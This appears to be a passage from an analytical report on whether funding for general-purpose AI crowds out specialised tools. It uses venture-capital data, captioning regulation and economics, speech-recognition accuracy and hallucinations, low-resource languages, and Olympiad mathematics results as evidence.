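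The share of investment that goes to general systems depends partly on how self-driving cars are classified. Startups raised $189 billion in February 2026, and three companies received 83 percent of it, according to Crunchbase data reported in *February was the biggest month in venture history* (Lazarus, 2026). One of the three was Waymo, whose AI only drives cars. The other two, both general-purpose laboratories, received 74 percent of the total. Waymo raised $16 billion, more than Stanford HAI records for all medical and healthcare AI in 2025. Investors will evidently pay for an expensive narrow system if they expect a large enough market for it.

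### Money that venture totals miss or count twice

Large companies pay for much of their AI work out of their own revenue, and venture capital databases do not record that spending. Stanford HAI reports that the yearly capital spending of the largest cloud companies has more than doubled since the release of ChatGPT. Google has committed $40 billion to data centres and AI infrastructure in Texas through 2027, and Microsoft has pledged $17.5 billion for AI infrastructure in India. Such spending does not divide neatly between general and narrow AI, because the same data centre may train a general model and run a customer's fraud detector.

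The private investment figures also leave out government money. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that Chinese state investment funds put $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. Its own database shows $131.8 billion of private AI investment in China from 2013 to 2025.

Other practices push the totals up. Stanford HAI's widest measure of corporate AI investment, $581.7 billion in 2025, includes $214 billion of mergers and acquisitions, in which one owner pays another for an existing company. Funding announcements can also repeat earlier promises. Anthropic's $65 billion round in the second quarter of 2026 included $15 billion that investors had already committed, according to PitchBook and NVCA. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (Gertz and Kilcrease, 2026) describes "circular financing", in which AI companies and their suppliers fund each other. If a chip maker invests $1 billion in a laboratory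 that spends it on the chip maker's products, the database records $1 billion of investment even though much of the money has returned to the chip maker.

The venture market could look much less concentrated in 2027 even if the same laboratories raise as much as before, because money that a listed company raises is not venture capital. OpenAI and Anthropic have filed confidentially to go public, and xAI, which also develops general models, has merged into SpaceX, which is already listed.

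### Whether general systems drew money away from specialised ones

If general systems crowd out specialised ones, funding for specialised companies should fall, or grow more slowly than it otherwise would, when the laboratories building general systems raise more money. A fall is easy to check for, but detecting slower growth requires a guess about how fast funding would have grown without the AI boom.

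Stanford HAI's figures show that funding for non-generative AI rose in 2025. Subtracting generative AI from the 2025 total leaves $173.8 billion for other AI companies, more than all private AI investment in 2024 ($151.5 billion). Generative funding more than tripled, so it was at most $57 billion in 2024, which leaves at least $94.5 billion for the rest. Non-generative funding therefore rose by between 15 and 84 percent, while its share of the total fell from at least 62 percent to 50 percent.

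The number of investments under $50 million also grew, from 2,951 to 4,464 (51 percent), while the number above $1 billion rose from 15 to 28. The number of newly funded AI companies grew by 71 percent to 3,499, and Stanford HAI classes only 311 of them as generative.

American data allow a longer test that includes 2026. The figures below come from PitchBook and NVCA's totals and percentages, in billions of dollars.

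| US venture funding | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All deals | 215.2 | 319.2 | 412.7 |
| AI companies | 115.8 | 209.0 | 355.9 |
| Other companies | 99.4 | 110.2 | 56.8 |
| Deals under $100 million | 94 | 106 | 51.4 |
| Share of money in deals under $100 million | 43.8% | 33.1% | 12.5% |

The share of money in smaller deals fell by almost three-quarters in two years, but the amount hardly changed. At the pace of the first half, deals under $100 million would total about $103 billion in 2026, compared with $106 billion in 2025. Companies outside AI also kept their funding. NVCA (2026) gives a total of $515.8 billion through September, with 82.7 percent going to AI. That leaves about $89 billion for other companies, already four-fifths of what they raised in all of 2025.

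US funding for non-AI startups fell from $237 billion in 2021 to $96 billion in 2023, but funding for AI companies also fell in those years, from $121 billion to $71 billion. These figures fit a general decline in venture capital better than a shift of money into AI.

The most direct evidence on specialised AI is PitchBook's split, although its categories are imperfect. The table combines the MUFG figures for 2025 with those in PitchBook's *Q1 2025 AI ML VC Trends* (2025) and Crowdfund Insider's *AI Venture Funding Reaches New Highs in Q1 2026, Report Reveals* (2026).

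| Period | Horizontal platforms | Vertical applications |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | Just under $50 billion, 425 deals | $19.2 billion, 1,022 deals |
| All of 2025 | $109 billion, 1,829 deals | $94 billion, 4,644 deals |
| First quarter of 2026 | $197 billion, 396 deals | $22 billion, 948 deals |

Between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, funding for horizontal platforms roughly quadrupled. Vertical applications raised 15 percent more money in 7 percent fewer deals, but their share of all AI funding fell from 26 percent to 9 percent. They also raised less in the first quarter of 2026 than their average of about $25 billion a quarter over the rest of 2025. This dip is at most weak evidence of crowding out, because it is well within the usual variation between quarters.

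Shares of investment are especially volatile because a few very large rounds dominate them. Horizontal platforms raised only $10.3 billion in the second quarter of 2025, according to PitchBook's *Q3 2025 AI VC Trends* (2025). PitchBook's totals for the first half of that year imply that vertical applications raised about $26 billion in the same quarter. Taken alone, these figures would suggest that investors preferred specialised tools.

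Evidence about the youngest companies is mixed. Worldwide seed funding, the first substantial money a startup raises, was 11 percent lower in February 2026 than a year earlier, according to Lazarus. *AI security took more than one in three cybersecurity seed funding deals* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the number of cybersecurity seed deals fell for a second consecutive quarter in the third quarter of 2026. *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* (Dominguez, 2026) describes a broader drop in deals. Databases often record small deals months late, though, so recent counts tend to be too low.

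PitchBook tries to correct for this delay in its American figures, and they show the opposite trend. It estimates that 5,674 companies raised their first venture round in the first half of 2026, while its *2026 US Venture Capital Outlook* counted 4,679 in all of 2024. PitchBook and NVCA explain that coding tools speed up development and that founders can build on an existing model without training their own. This explanation matches the theory of general-purpose technologies. As in the captioning example, reuse makes a tool cheaper to build, which would produce more startups that each need less money.

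The money for the laboratories may also come from investors who would not have funded a small toolmaker. Ginger Chambless of J.P. Morgan, writing in the same PitchBook and NVCA report, says that investing in the leading laboratories increasingly resembles infrastructure finance, with very large sums and long waits for returns. Other funds specialise in young companies and spread their money over many of them. The less these two groups of investors overlap, the less funding for the laboratories can crowd out funding for small toolmakers.

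Crowding out remains possible for two reasons. If the laboratories have bid up engineers' pay, steady funding may buy less than it used to, and investment totals would not show this. The funds that back small companies are also under strain. NVCA counted only 81 first-time venture funds that finished raising money in the first nine months of 2026, and at that pace the year would be the lowest in a decade. Funds of $500 million or more took 78.1 percent of the capital, and a fund of that size has little reason to make a $2 million investment. If this reduces funding for narrow tools, the effect may not appear for several years.

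### Whether investors avoid what a laboratory might copy

Narrow tools could lose funding even if capital is plentiful, because they may fall in a "kill zone". This is the range of products so close to a dominant company's business that investors avoid them, expecting the company to copy or absorb whatever succeeds. The idea became common in debates about search engines and social networks, and it fits AI well because a laboratory can sometimes add a competing feature by improving its model.

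The captioning example shows how strong the fear would have to be. With the help of a general model, the tool cost $500,000 and brought in $900,000. Suppose investors think the model's developer might add the same captions for free, leaving the tool with no revenue. They will refuse to fund it if they put the chance of this above 44 percent, because the expected revenue would be less than $500,000.

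Their refusal is not a mistake if the laboratory does add equally good captions. The public loses when the threat of copying stops a tool from being built and the laboratory then builds a worse one or none at all. This might happen with captions in a minority language that few of the laboratory's customers speak.

There was some sign of this fear in February 2026, when software and technology shares lost between $1 trillion and $2 trillion within days. Lazarus attributes the fall to anxiety about AI, with software companies hit hardest. But Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet and other large technology companies also fell, because investors doubted that their spending on AI would pay off. The fall therefore reflected both fear that AI would replace other products and fear that it would disappoint. It also involved established companies, not the startups that build most new tools.

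Private investors did not obviously retreat. PitchBook's *Q1 2026 Enterprise SaaS VC Trends* (2026) described the quarter as "SaaS-pocalypse, not in VC" (SaaS is software that customers rent online). Deal value reached a record $173 billion, but this figure is poor evidence about investment in specialised software because PitchBook also counts OpenAI and Anthropic as SaaS. PitchBook's *Clash of the Titans* (2026) leaves out the large model developers and still finds steady growth in business-software investment since early 2024, but its data end in September 2025, several months before shares fell. PitchBook's *Q3 2025 Emerging Tech Indicator* (2025) also found that leading investors' early-stage deals had been moving from horizontal platforms towards applications.

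Coding tools are the hardest case for the kill-zone theory to explain. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell them, so investors should have been especially wary of funding competitors. But in November 2025 investors put $2.3 billion into Anysphere, the maker of the coding assistant Cursor, and SpaceX has since announced that it will buy Cursor for $60 billion. Google had earlier agreed to pay $2.4 billion to license technology from Windsurf, another coding startup, and hired some of its key staff. The prospect of selling to a larger company can attract investors as well as deter them. However, programming is an enormous market, and a captioning startup has little chance of a similar offer.

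Devin Thomas, who heads technology mergers at J.P. Morgan, sees strong demand for startups that have their own data and a proven AI product. That suggests investors look for products that an AI laboratory can't easily reproduce. A tool trained on hospital records that nobody else may use would be hard to reproduce, unlike one that adds little to another company's model. If there is a kill zone in AI, it probably covers only some kinds of narrow tool.

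### What the totals say about social value

Some investors believe that single-purpose products already get too much money. Nisha Dua of BBG Ventures, interviewed in the PitchBook and NVCA report, says many venture funds are crowding into a "commodity middle" that includes general AI products, tools for one problem and thin layers over other companies' models. Rick Zullo of Equal Ventures describes a different problem in the same interview, saying that strong, growing companies with cash coming in "end up looking like zombies in venture portfolios" when they are out of fashion.

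Both remarks concern financial returns, and venture capital is an imperfect measure even of those. Venture funds expect most of their companies to disappoint and rely on a few enormous successes to compensate. They may turn down a company whose tool would repay its costs within three years because the company will never be worth a billion dollars. That company can sometimes borrow or grow from its own revenue instead, in which case it would be missing from these databases even though it had enough money.

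Large investment in general systems doesn't prove that they receive too much, either. Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* (2026) warns that cheap models that anyone can download threaten the leading laboratories' position. If prices fell far enough, investors in those laboratories could lose heavily while users, including the makers of narrow tools, gained, so the investment could still be good for the public.

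The most useful figure for judging social value comes from user surveys, not investment data. Stanford HAI reports a study in which Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked Americans how much they would accept to give up all generative AI tools for a month. The average among users was $125 in early 2026, but the median was only $11.40, so a minority of users accounts for most of the value. The total for American consumers is $172 billion a year. At the time, OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of about $44 billion a year from businesses and consumers worldwide. Even if we compare all of that revenue with the gains of American consumers alone, the two companies collected only about a fifth of the total of revenue and consumer gains.

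A share that low suggests too little investment in the technology, before any allowance for harm. But it is an average and does not measure the value of the next dollar invested. Stanford HAI gives no matching figure for narrow tools, so the two cannot be compared. The amount of venture capital a tool's developers raise does not show whether they collect a tenth of its value or half. Measuring that share requires a market small enough for its users, prices and costs to be observed.

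## How captioning, a low-risk tool, gets paid for

Captioning firms publish accounts or announce their funding, a US regulator sets some captioning prices by the minute, and researchers test the software on shared recordings. Captions appeared on television in the early 1970s, long before most of the laws that now require them, so it is possible to compare demand with and without a legal requirement.

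### From audio to timed text

Whisper, a speech-recognition model that OpenAI released for anyone to use in 2022, illustrates how captioning software works. It takes up to 30 seconds of audio at a time and measures how strong each pitch is from moment to moment. An encoder turns these measurements into a numerical description of the sounds. A decoder then writes the transcript one fragment at a time, choosing each fragment to fit both the sounds and the words before it. The decoder also writes time markers, which the captioning program uses to decide when to show each line.

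Using earlier words helps the decoder choose between "there" and "their", but it can also lead the model to write a fluent sentence that nobody said. Another design, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), assigns letters directly to each moment of sound and runs much faster. Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues timed both designs on the same chip in *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025). A CTC model from NVIDIA transcribed 2,730 hours of audio per hour, while Whisper large-v3 transcribed 146. The two models made about the same number of errors on short English clips.

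The usual measure of accuracy is the word error rate. It adds up the wrong words (S), missing words (D) and extra words (I), and divides by the number of words the person actually spoke (N):

WER = (S + D + I) ÷ N

If a speaker says "the clinic will not open on Monday" and the caption reads "the clinic will now open Monday", one of the seven spoken words is wrong and another is missing, so the word error rate is 2/7, or 29 percent. The formula gives both errors the same weight, although the missing "on" doesn't change the meaning and the wrong "now" could send a patient to the clinic on a day it is closed.

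Srivastav and colleagues compare 86 systems on 12 sets of recordings. They remove punctuation, capital letters and fillers such as "um" before counting errors, so a caption without full stops scores no worse. These are some of their results from March 2026, in percent:

| System | Short English clips | Longer English recordings | Five other European languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Labs Transcribe | 5.4 | 9.7 | 3.8 |
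| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 5.8 | 7.3 | 2.7 |
| Microsoft Phi 4 Multimodal | 6.0 | not listed | 4.4 |
| AssemblyAI Universal 3 Pro | 6.2 | 8.3 | 3.2 |
| OpenAI Whisper large-v3 | 7.4 | 11.2 | 4.8 |

Phi 4 Multimodal, which also handles text and images, is the only general system among the ten best on short English clips. It makes about one more error per 170 words than the leader, a gap of 0.6 percentage points. The specialised systems also draw on general ones, since five of the nine use a language model as their decoder.

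The error rates are higher for longer recordings, which include company earnings calls and interviews from a collection of African American speech. Accent may explain part of the increase, but so may hesitation, background noise and how a program divides long audio. None of the 12 sets consists of deaf or disordered speech. The scores therefore indicate how well a deaf viewer can follow hearing speakers, but not how well colleagues could follow captions of a deaf person's own speech.

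### Who has paid

Captioning a programme costs the same however many people watch it, so the cost is easiest to recover from a large audience. *Closed Captioning and Video Description of Video Programming*, a 1996 report to Congress by the US Federal Communications Commission, put the cost at $800 to $2,500 per hour for recorded programmes and $150 to $1,200 per hour for live ones. The Department of Education paid about 40 percent, and advertisers, charities, producers and distributors paid the rest. The federal money went only to programmes with the largest audiences, such as national news, where each dollar reached the most viewers. Programmes for small audiences were less likely to have captions, as were live sport and programmes in languages other than English.

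Five laws now put duties on companies and public bodies:

| Law | Takes effect | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Television Decoder Circuitry Act (US, 1990) | July 1993 | Television sets of 13 inches or more must be able to display captions |
| Telecommunications Act (US, 1996) | In stages, to January 2006 for new programmes | New English-language television must have captions, with some exceptions |
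| Twenty-First Century Communications and Video Accessibility Act (US, 2010) | Rules adopted in January 2012 | Full-length programmes shown on television with captions must keep them online |
| Justice Department web rule (US, 2024) | April 2027 or April 2028 | State and local governments must make websites and apps accessible |
| European Accessibility Act (EU, 2019) | June 2025 | Services that give access to television must transmit its subtitles properly |

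Before the decoder law, people who wanted captions bought a separate decoder. The law spread that cost across everyone who bought a television after 1993. According to the FCC's 1996 report, 25 million sets with decoders were sold in 1995 alone, which gave broadcasters a much larger potential audience for captions.

Distributors, such as broadcasters and cable companies, are mainly responsible for captioning programmes. According to the Described and Captioned Media Program (2008), a service funded by the Department of Education, the FCC expected distributors to pass this responsibility to producers by contract, because captions are usually cheapest to add during production. The 2010 law extended the requirement to some internet video. *FCC Releases IP Video Closed Captioning Rules* (2012), by the law firm Wiley, explains that the rules cover full-length video that has already appeared on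 television with captions, but not video made only for the internet.

The web rule would cover many of those videos when a public body publishes them. It applies to public colleges, including the material in their online course systems, according to Campus Technology's *DOJ Extends Deadline for ADA Title II Compliance* (2026). The rule's technical standard requires captions on both recorded and live video. However, the Department of Justice's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) postponed the first deadline with four days left. Governments serving at least 50,000 people now have until 26 April 2027, and smaller ones and special districts have until 26 April 2028.

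The Department said it had overestimated the staff and technology available to public bodies. A disability organisation opposed any delay, arguing that the rule was already a compromise reached after 14 years of consideration, but the Department was not persuaded. According to Reed Smith's *DOJ extends digital accessibility compliance dates under Title II of the ADA*, the Department also plans to review the requirements further, so they may change too.

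The European Accessibility Act leaves the number of programmes that must have subtitles to national law. It requires services such as broadcasters' apps to transmit existing subtitles in good quality and in sync with the picture. TipRanks' *AI-Media Technologies Achieves Strong Growth and Expands Global Presence* credits favourable regulation for one captioning firm's growth in Europe, but does not name the law.

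In the United States, a levy on telephone and internet-calling companies pays for captioned telephone calls. Under the FCC's *Telecommunications Relay Services and Speech-to-Speech Services* (2026), providers receive $0.95 a minute for fully automatic captions and $1.45 when a person helps to produce them. The levy also supports other services, including sign-language interpreters for video calls, and all of these services together need $1.56 billion for the year starting in July 2026.

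This arrangement pays a provider the same amount for a poor customer as for a rich one, but the regulator has to choose the right price. The FCC's *Internet Protocol Captioned Telephone Service Compensation* (2020) says the agency found in 2018 that its payments were far above providers' costs and that the gap was growing. The agency first allowed fully automatic captions that same year, according to the FCC's *Order Denying Petition for Reconsideration of 2020 IP CTS Compensation Order* (2023). The rate for automatic captions has fallen from $1.17 a minute in the first year of the current payment plan to $0.95.

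### How much of the demand comes from the law

Television in the early 1990s suggests that without a legal duty, captions would cover popular programmes and little else. In 1993 nearly all prime-time broadcast television had captions, but only 5 to 10 percent of basic cable programming did, according to Gallaudet University's *Closed Captioning*. The market alone would have captioned less of prime time, because federal money paid part of the cost.

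Many classroom videos also lacked captions. Education Week (1998) describes a 1994 survey of 175 public-school teachers with deaf children in their classes. More than two-thirds had shown videos without captions that school year, and only about 10 percent said all their videos were captioned. The head of a captioning programme explained that most available material was not captioned and that "there's no law that says it has to be".

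Captioning gained new customers as the 2006 television deadline approached. TV Technology's *Closed Caption Deadline Nears* quotes a sales executive at the National Captioning Institute, who estimated that about three-quarters of stations already complied and said the others were hurrying to do so, with calls coming in every day. His account fits the earlier figures for cable, though as a captioning salesman he had reason to exaggerate demand.

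Some customers buy captions even though no law requires them to. The FCC's 1996 report mentions that subscription channels such as HBO seemed to think captions attracted subscribers, and hearing people use them in bars and gyms. More recently, Tarre (2026), in *Wordly rises in Inc. 5000 as AI translation demand grows*, reports that Wordly, which sells live translation and captions for meetings and events, increased its revenue by 668 percent over three years. That figure combines translation and captioning, and such a large percentage increase is easier to reach from a small base.

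The share of demand that depends on law therefore varies widely. It is nearly all of the demand for captioned phone calls in the United States, probably most of the demand for captions on small television channels, and much less for business meetings. Even a single customer may have mixed motives. A university might caption lectures because the law requires it, then find that students who speak English as a second language use the captions most.

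Verbit, a transcription company, advertises its automatic audio description (a spoken account of what is on screen) as a way to meet the postponed web rule's requirements. The postponement makes it possible to test whether legal deadlines drive purchases of such products. If they do, sales to state universities and city governments should have been delayed by about a year, while sales to private companies should have changed little.

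Today's market may also depend less on mandates than evidence from the 1990s suggests. When captions cost $2,000 an hour, a small cable channel had a strong reason to leave them out. Automatic captions cost far less, so some of those channels might now add them by choice.

### What the general laboratories contributed

Much of that fall in cost came from companies that also build general systems. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports that OpenAI trained the first Whisper on 680,000 hours of speech. Few captioning firms could have collected that much. Whisper handles 99 languages, and anyone can download it and build a product on it without paying OpenAI.

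Other developers used Whisper as a starting point. About a third of the open models that Srivastav and colleagues list build on its encoder. Some developers also train smaller models on Whisper's transcripts. According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), Distil-Whisper and the Japanese model Kotoba-Whisper were both trained this way.

OpenAI is no longer the main source of free speech-recognition models. Of the 86 systems on the leaderboard, 74 are open, and the largest contributors are NVIDIA with 18 models and Meta with 14. Several of these models are more accurate than Whisper, so a new captioning firm can start with a good English model for free.

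The same companies also give captions away to the public. Google has offered automatic captions on Android phones since 2019, and Apple on iPhones since 2022. The meeting software company Zoom has its own speech model, which came second on the leaderboard's short English clips. Users pay for these captions only indirectly, through the price of a phone or a meeting subscription. Free models lower costs for specialised captioning firms, but built-in captions reduce demand for their products.

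### What happened to the specialised firms

Both effects appear at AI-Media, an Australian company that began with human captioners more than twenty years ago. The table uses figures from AI-Media's *Appendix 4E Preliminary final report* (2026), with hardware calculated by subtraction.

| A$ million | Year to June 2025 | Year to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Software subscriptions | 24.0 | 34.1 |
| Hardware and other technology | 17.1 | 10.7 |
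| Services, mostly human captioning | 23.8 | 15.4 |
| Total revenue | 64.9 | 60.2 |
| Loss after tax | 1.7 | 4.2 |

AI does not seem to explain the fall in the company's revenue. Software revenue grew by A$10.1 million while services revenue fell by A$8.4 million, so total revenue would have risen if hardware sales had held steady. Revenue is also a poor measure of social value. If a broadcaster replaces human captioners with software that does the job as well for half the price, the captioning firm's revenue falls, but viewers get equally good captions and the broadcaster saves money.

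AI-Media's *FY26 Results* (2026) reports a gross margin of about 85 percent on recurring revenue, meaning that about 85 cents of each dollar remain after the direct cost of supplying the service. This high margin is roughly the markup measure in Acemoglu's formula for comparing two technologies. The company still made a loss because its overheads of A$47.6 million exceeded its gross profit of A$43.8 million. Those overheads include growing spending on new products, such as translated speech.

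The company competes on security, reliability and connections to broadcasters' equipment, and does not depend on having the best speech model. It calls its approach "model-agnostic", meaning it can use whichever AI model suits the job. It has kept all of its 20 largest customers for five years. Even so, its annual report lists rapid advances in AI as a business risk, and during the year the board withdrew its 2029 financial targets.

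Verbit raised far more money, $600 million according to CTech's *Verbit reduces headcount again amid AI transition*. That is about 0.3 percent of what OpenAI and Anthropic raised in the first half of 2026, but it is a large sum for a firm with around 500 staff. In November 2021, CTech reported that investors had valued Verbit at $2 billion, twice its value six months earlier. The company has since had four rounds of layoffs.

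Free models and built-in captions may have contributed to Verbit's troubles, but they cannot explain its first layoffs, in July 2022, because OpenAI did not release Whisper until two months later. Venture funding was already falling across the technology industry. Verbit may have raised more in 2021 than its market could justify, which would be a case of overfunding.

If a plain transcript costs almost nothing, firms have to find something else to charge for, and several captioning specialists are now adding other services. AI-Media has added translation, synthetic voices and audio description. Rylo, which started as a provider of captioned phone calls under the name Nagish, is expanding into a broader communication service for deaf people, according to Hearing Health & Technology Matters' *From Captions to Context* (2026).

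English captioning seems to have enough funding. Customers have many suppliers, new firms can get good models for free, and investors have funded large losses. An extra million dollars would probably improve English captioning software only slightly.

### Languages with few customers

The situation is very different for most of the world's languages. Whisper nominally covers 99 of more than 7,000, and its accuracy on many of those is poor. *Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025) reports an average character error rate of 22.6 percent for Whisper large-v3 across 81 languages. This rate is calculated in the same way as the word error rate, but with characters instead of words.

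Keren and colleagues, most of them at Meta, built a speech-recognition model for more than 1,600 languages, including over 500 that no earlier system had covered. In a comparison with Whisper on 81 languages, the model had an error rate of 5.6 percent and beat Whisper on 65 of them. Whisper did slightly better on a separate test of eight widely used languages, with an error rate of 2.0 percent against 2.4.

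A system can support a language but transcribe it too poorly to be useful. The table shows how many languages had character error rates below 10 percent, the team's threshold for good quality, grouped by the hours of transcribed speech available for training.

| Training speech per language | Languages tested | Under 10 percent character error |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50 hours | 249 | 236 |
| 10 to 50 hours | 881 | 841 |
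| Less than 10 hours | 546 | 195 |

The total is 1,272 languages, about 18 percent of the world's languages. Even that count overstates how well captioning would work. If one letter in ten were wrong at random and words had five letters each, about 41 percent of words would contain an error. Real errors tend to cluster, so the true figure would be lower, but captions near the threshold would still be hard to read. Much of the available speech in small languages comes from recordings of religious texts, which are clearer than conversation. Many people also mix two languages in one sentence, which a test on one language at a time does not capture.

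The table also suggests that fairly little extra speech data is needed. Only 36 percent of languages with less than 10 hours of speech meet the threshold, compared with 95 percent of those with 10 to 50 hours. Adding 20 hours for each of the 351 languages in the under-10-hour group that missed the threshold would take about 7,000 hours of recordings. Some would probably still miss it, for example because their spelling is not standardised, but the cost would be tiny compared with what laboratories building general systems raise.

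Keren and colleagues explain why so few organisations have done this work. Developers have to find native speakers, sometimes in remote places, and pay them to record and transcribe speech. Some speakers are not comfortable writing their own language, so typists have to help. When the team checked 206 languages, they found 20 whose recordings had the wrong language code. Researchers also get little recognition, because improving a model's performance in a small language rarely changes its score on popular benchmarks.

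The risk of losing accuracy in English gives commercial developers another reason not to add languages. When NVIDIA expanded its Parakeet model from English to 25 languages, the English error rate rose from 6.05 to 6.32 percent, according to Srivastav and colleagues. Meta's model does even worse in English, with its best version ranking 53rd. A company that earns most of its revenue from English speakers may not want to accept even a small loss of accuracy to serve people who pay little or nothing.

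Most of the money for small languages has therefore come from funders that don't need to earn it back from users. Meta set out to commission ten hours of speech in each of 350 to 400 languages, and released the recordings and the model free. It also supported community projects, including African Next Voices, which aims to record tens of thousands of hours in up to 20 of Africa's most spoken languages and also receives money from the Gates Foundation. Mozilla's Common Voice, where volunteers contribute recordings, added more than 170 language communities with Meta's support and now covers over 300 languages. Another project produced data for 11 African languages.

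General models did not close this gap by themselves. Keren and colleagues note that progress in large language models has mainly benefited languages that already had plenty of data. The system that reduced the gap is a narrow tool, although its decoder borrows the design of a language model. Its developer can afford to give it away because of its other businesses. Communities can add a language by supplying a few transcribed recordings, and the smallest version runs on low-power devices. But someone still has to turn the free speech model into a captioning service and maintain it for each group of speakers.

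The best evidence of underfunding in captioning comes from small languages. The benefits could be large, since speech recognition can make oral archives searchable and let people use voice commands in their own language, and the cost per language appears modest. English captioning is evidence against a general rule that markets underfund narrow tools. Since both outcomes occur in one industry, the number of paying customers seems to matter more than whether a tool is narrow. Captioning cannot show how common each outcome is elsewhere, because few other narrow tools have both laws that require people to buy them and free models that do most of the task.

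### Sentences that nobody said

Captioning software can invent statements that nobody made. This danger is easy to overlook because captioning appears safe, since a caption can't act on anything and viewers often notice when it is wrong. In a 2024 study, Koenecke and colleagues used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection built around people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, about 1 percent of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that were not in the audio. Of these, 38 percent were explicitly harmful, for example because they described violence or invented facts about someone.

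That is around 50 harmful transcripts in 13,000, a low rate for one short clip but a worrying one for software that transcribes millions of hours. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) notes that Koenecke and colleagues found more invented text in recordings with long pauses, which are common in the speech of people with aphasia. The people most at risk of being mistranscribed may therefore be those who find it hardest to correct the errors.

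The word error rate does not distinguish invented sentences from minor errors. An invented sentence of ten words adds only one percentage point to the rate for a thousand-word interview, the same as ten misspelt names. *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024) found invented sentences in 4 of 16 conversations. In one, a woman was describing her mother's death, and Whisper added a line about a beloved wife.

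Silence and noise cause invented text much more often than speech does, because the decoder tends to write something even when there is nothing to transcribe. Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3 percent of clips without speech in one test and for 87 percent in another, reported in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026). The rate depends on the type and length of the sounds. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) found that four other systems also wrote text for 25 to 36 percent of its noise-only files.

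Aparin and colleagues cut Whisper's hallucination rate on audio without speech from 87 to 27 percent, with little loss of accuracy on speech, by adjusting the model's internal signals as it ran rather than retraining it. *Calm-Whisper* reports a reduction of more than 80 percent. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) takes the simpler approach of collecting the phrases Whisper most often invents so that a program can delete them. These results come from audio without speech, so they don't show how often the methods would catch a plausible sentence inserted into a real conversation.

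*Calm-Whisper* suggests that reviewers can usually recognise and remove invented text when there is real speech around it. A television company's staff can do this by listening to the recording. A deaf person reading live captions can't, and has to judge a sentence by whether it seems plausible, but the decoder is good at making invented text plausible.

The harm an invented sentence does depends on what the transcript is for. In a comedy programme it may cause a moment's confusion. In a doctor's notes it could record a drug the patient never took, and another doctor might act on it months later. Lawyers are among Verbit's customers, and an invented threat in a witness interview could damage someone's case. Verbit has human editors correct the software's transcripts, which reduces the risk but brings back much of the cost that automation removed. A cheaper safeguard is to keep the original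 audio and link each line of the transcript to it, so a doctor or lawyer can listen to any sentence that matters.

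## Whether specialised systems keep up with general ones

As the captioning example showed, a specialised tool is worth only what it adds to the next-best option, which is often a general model the customer already uses. Low funding may be a sign of neglect, but only if the specialised tool is better than that option, or as good and much cheaper.

In English speech recognition, specialised models hold most of the top places, but by small margins. The gaps are wider in some other fields, with specialised models ahead in some of these and general models in others.

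### Mathematics

General models overtook a specialised system in mathematics within about a year. The specialised system combined two programs, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, which Google DeepMind tried on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students with six problems worth seven points each. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), a version of the general model Gemini translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, and AlphaProof searched for proofs or disproofs of them. AlphaProof then trained on each proof that Lean accepted, which helped it solve harder problems.

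The two programs solved four problems and scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal. People translated the problems into formal language by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, advantages that students don't have. The programs solved neither of the combinatorics problems, which concern counting and arranging things.

| Olympiad | System | Result | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 (specialised) | 28 of 42 | Problems translated by hand, up to three days |
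| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think (general) | 35 of 42 | Official wording, 4.5-hour time limit |
| 2025 | OpenAI reasoning model (general) | 5 of 6 problems | Official wording, two 4.5-hour sessions, no tools |
| 2026 | Models from Huawei and Xiaohongshu | 42 of 42 | Set time limit, graded by the organisers |
| 2026 | Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and Axiom Math | 42 of 42 | An investor's own test |

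The problems change every year, so these scores are only roughly comparable. But the 2025 models did better than the 2024 pair despite stricter conditions, as Google DeepMind (2025) noted when announcing Gemini's result. Alexander Wei of OpenAI, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, said his team's model succeeded "not via narrow, task-specific methodology" but through advances in general-purpose training. Gemini had slightly more specialised preparation. According to TechBriefly (2025), Google gave it a collection of good solutions and some general tips on Olympiad problems.

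The 2026 results come from The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Axiom Math is a startup that specialises in mathematics, so a specialist can still match the general models on this test. However, we can't tell from this test which system is best, because they all got full marks.

Research problems are harder, and general models have solved some famous ones. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that a general-purpose model had disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős expected the maximum to grow only slightly faster than n. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs for a fixed δ above zero, and Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. The proof applies algebraic number theory to a geometry question, so broad knowledge probably helped. By contrast, AlphaProof's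 developers acknowledged that it had trouble with other kinds of difficult problem, according to Nature Asia (2025).

Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 with the general model Claude. This took months of expert guidance. According to Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Quanta Magazine contrasted this with the 377 results OpenAI released in October, most of which needed only a single prompt.

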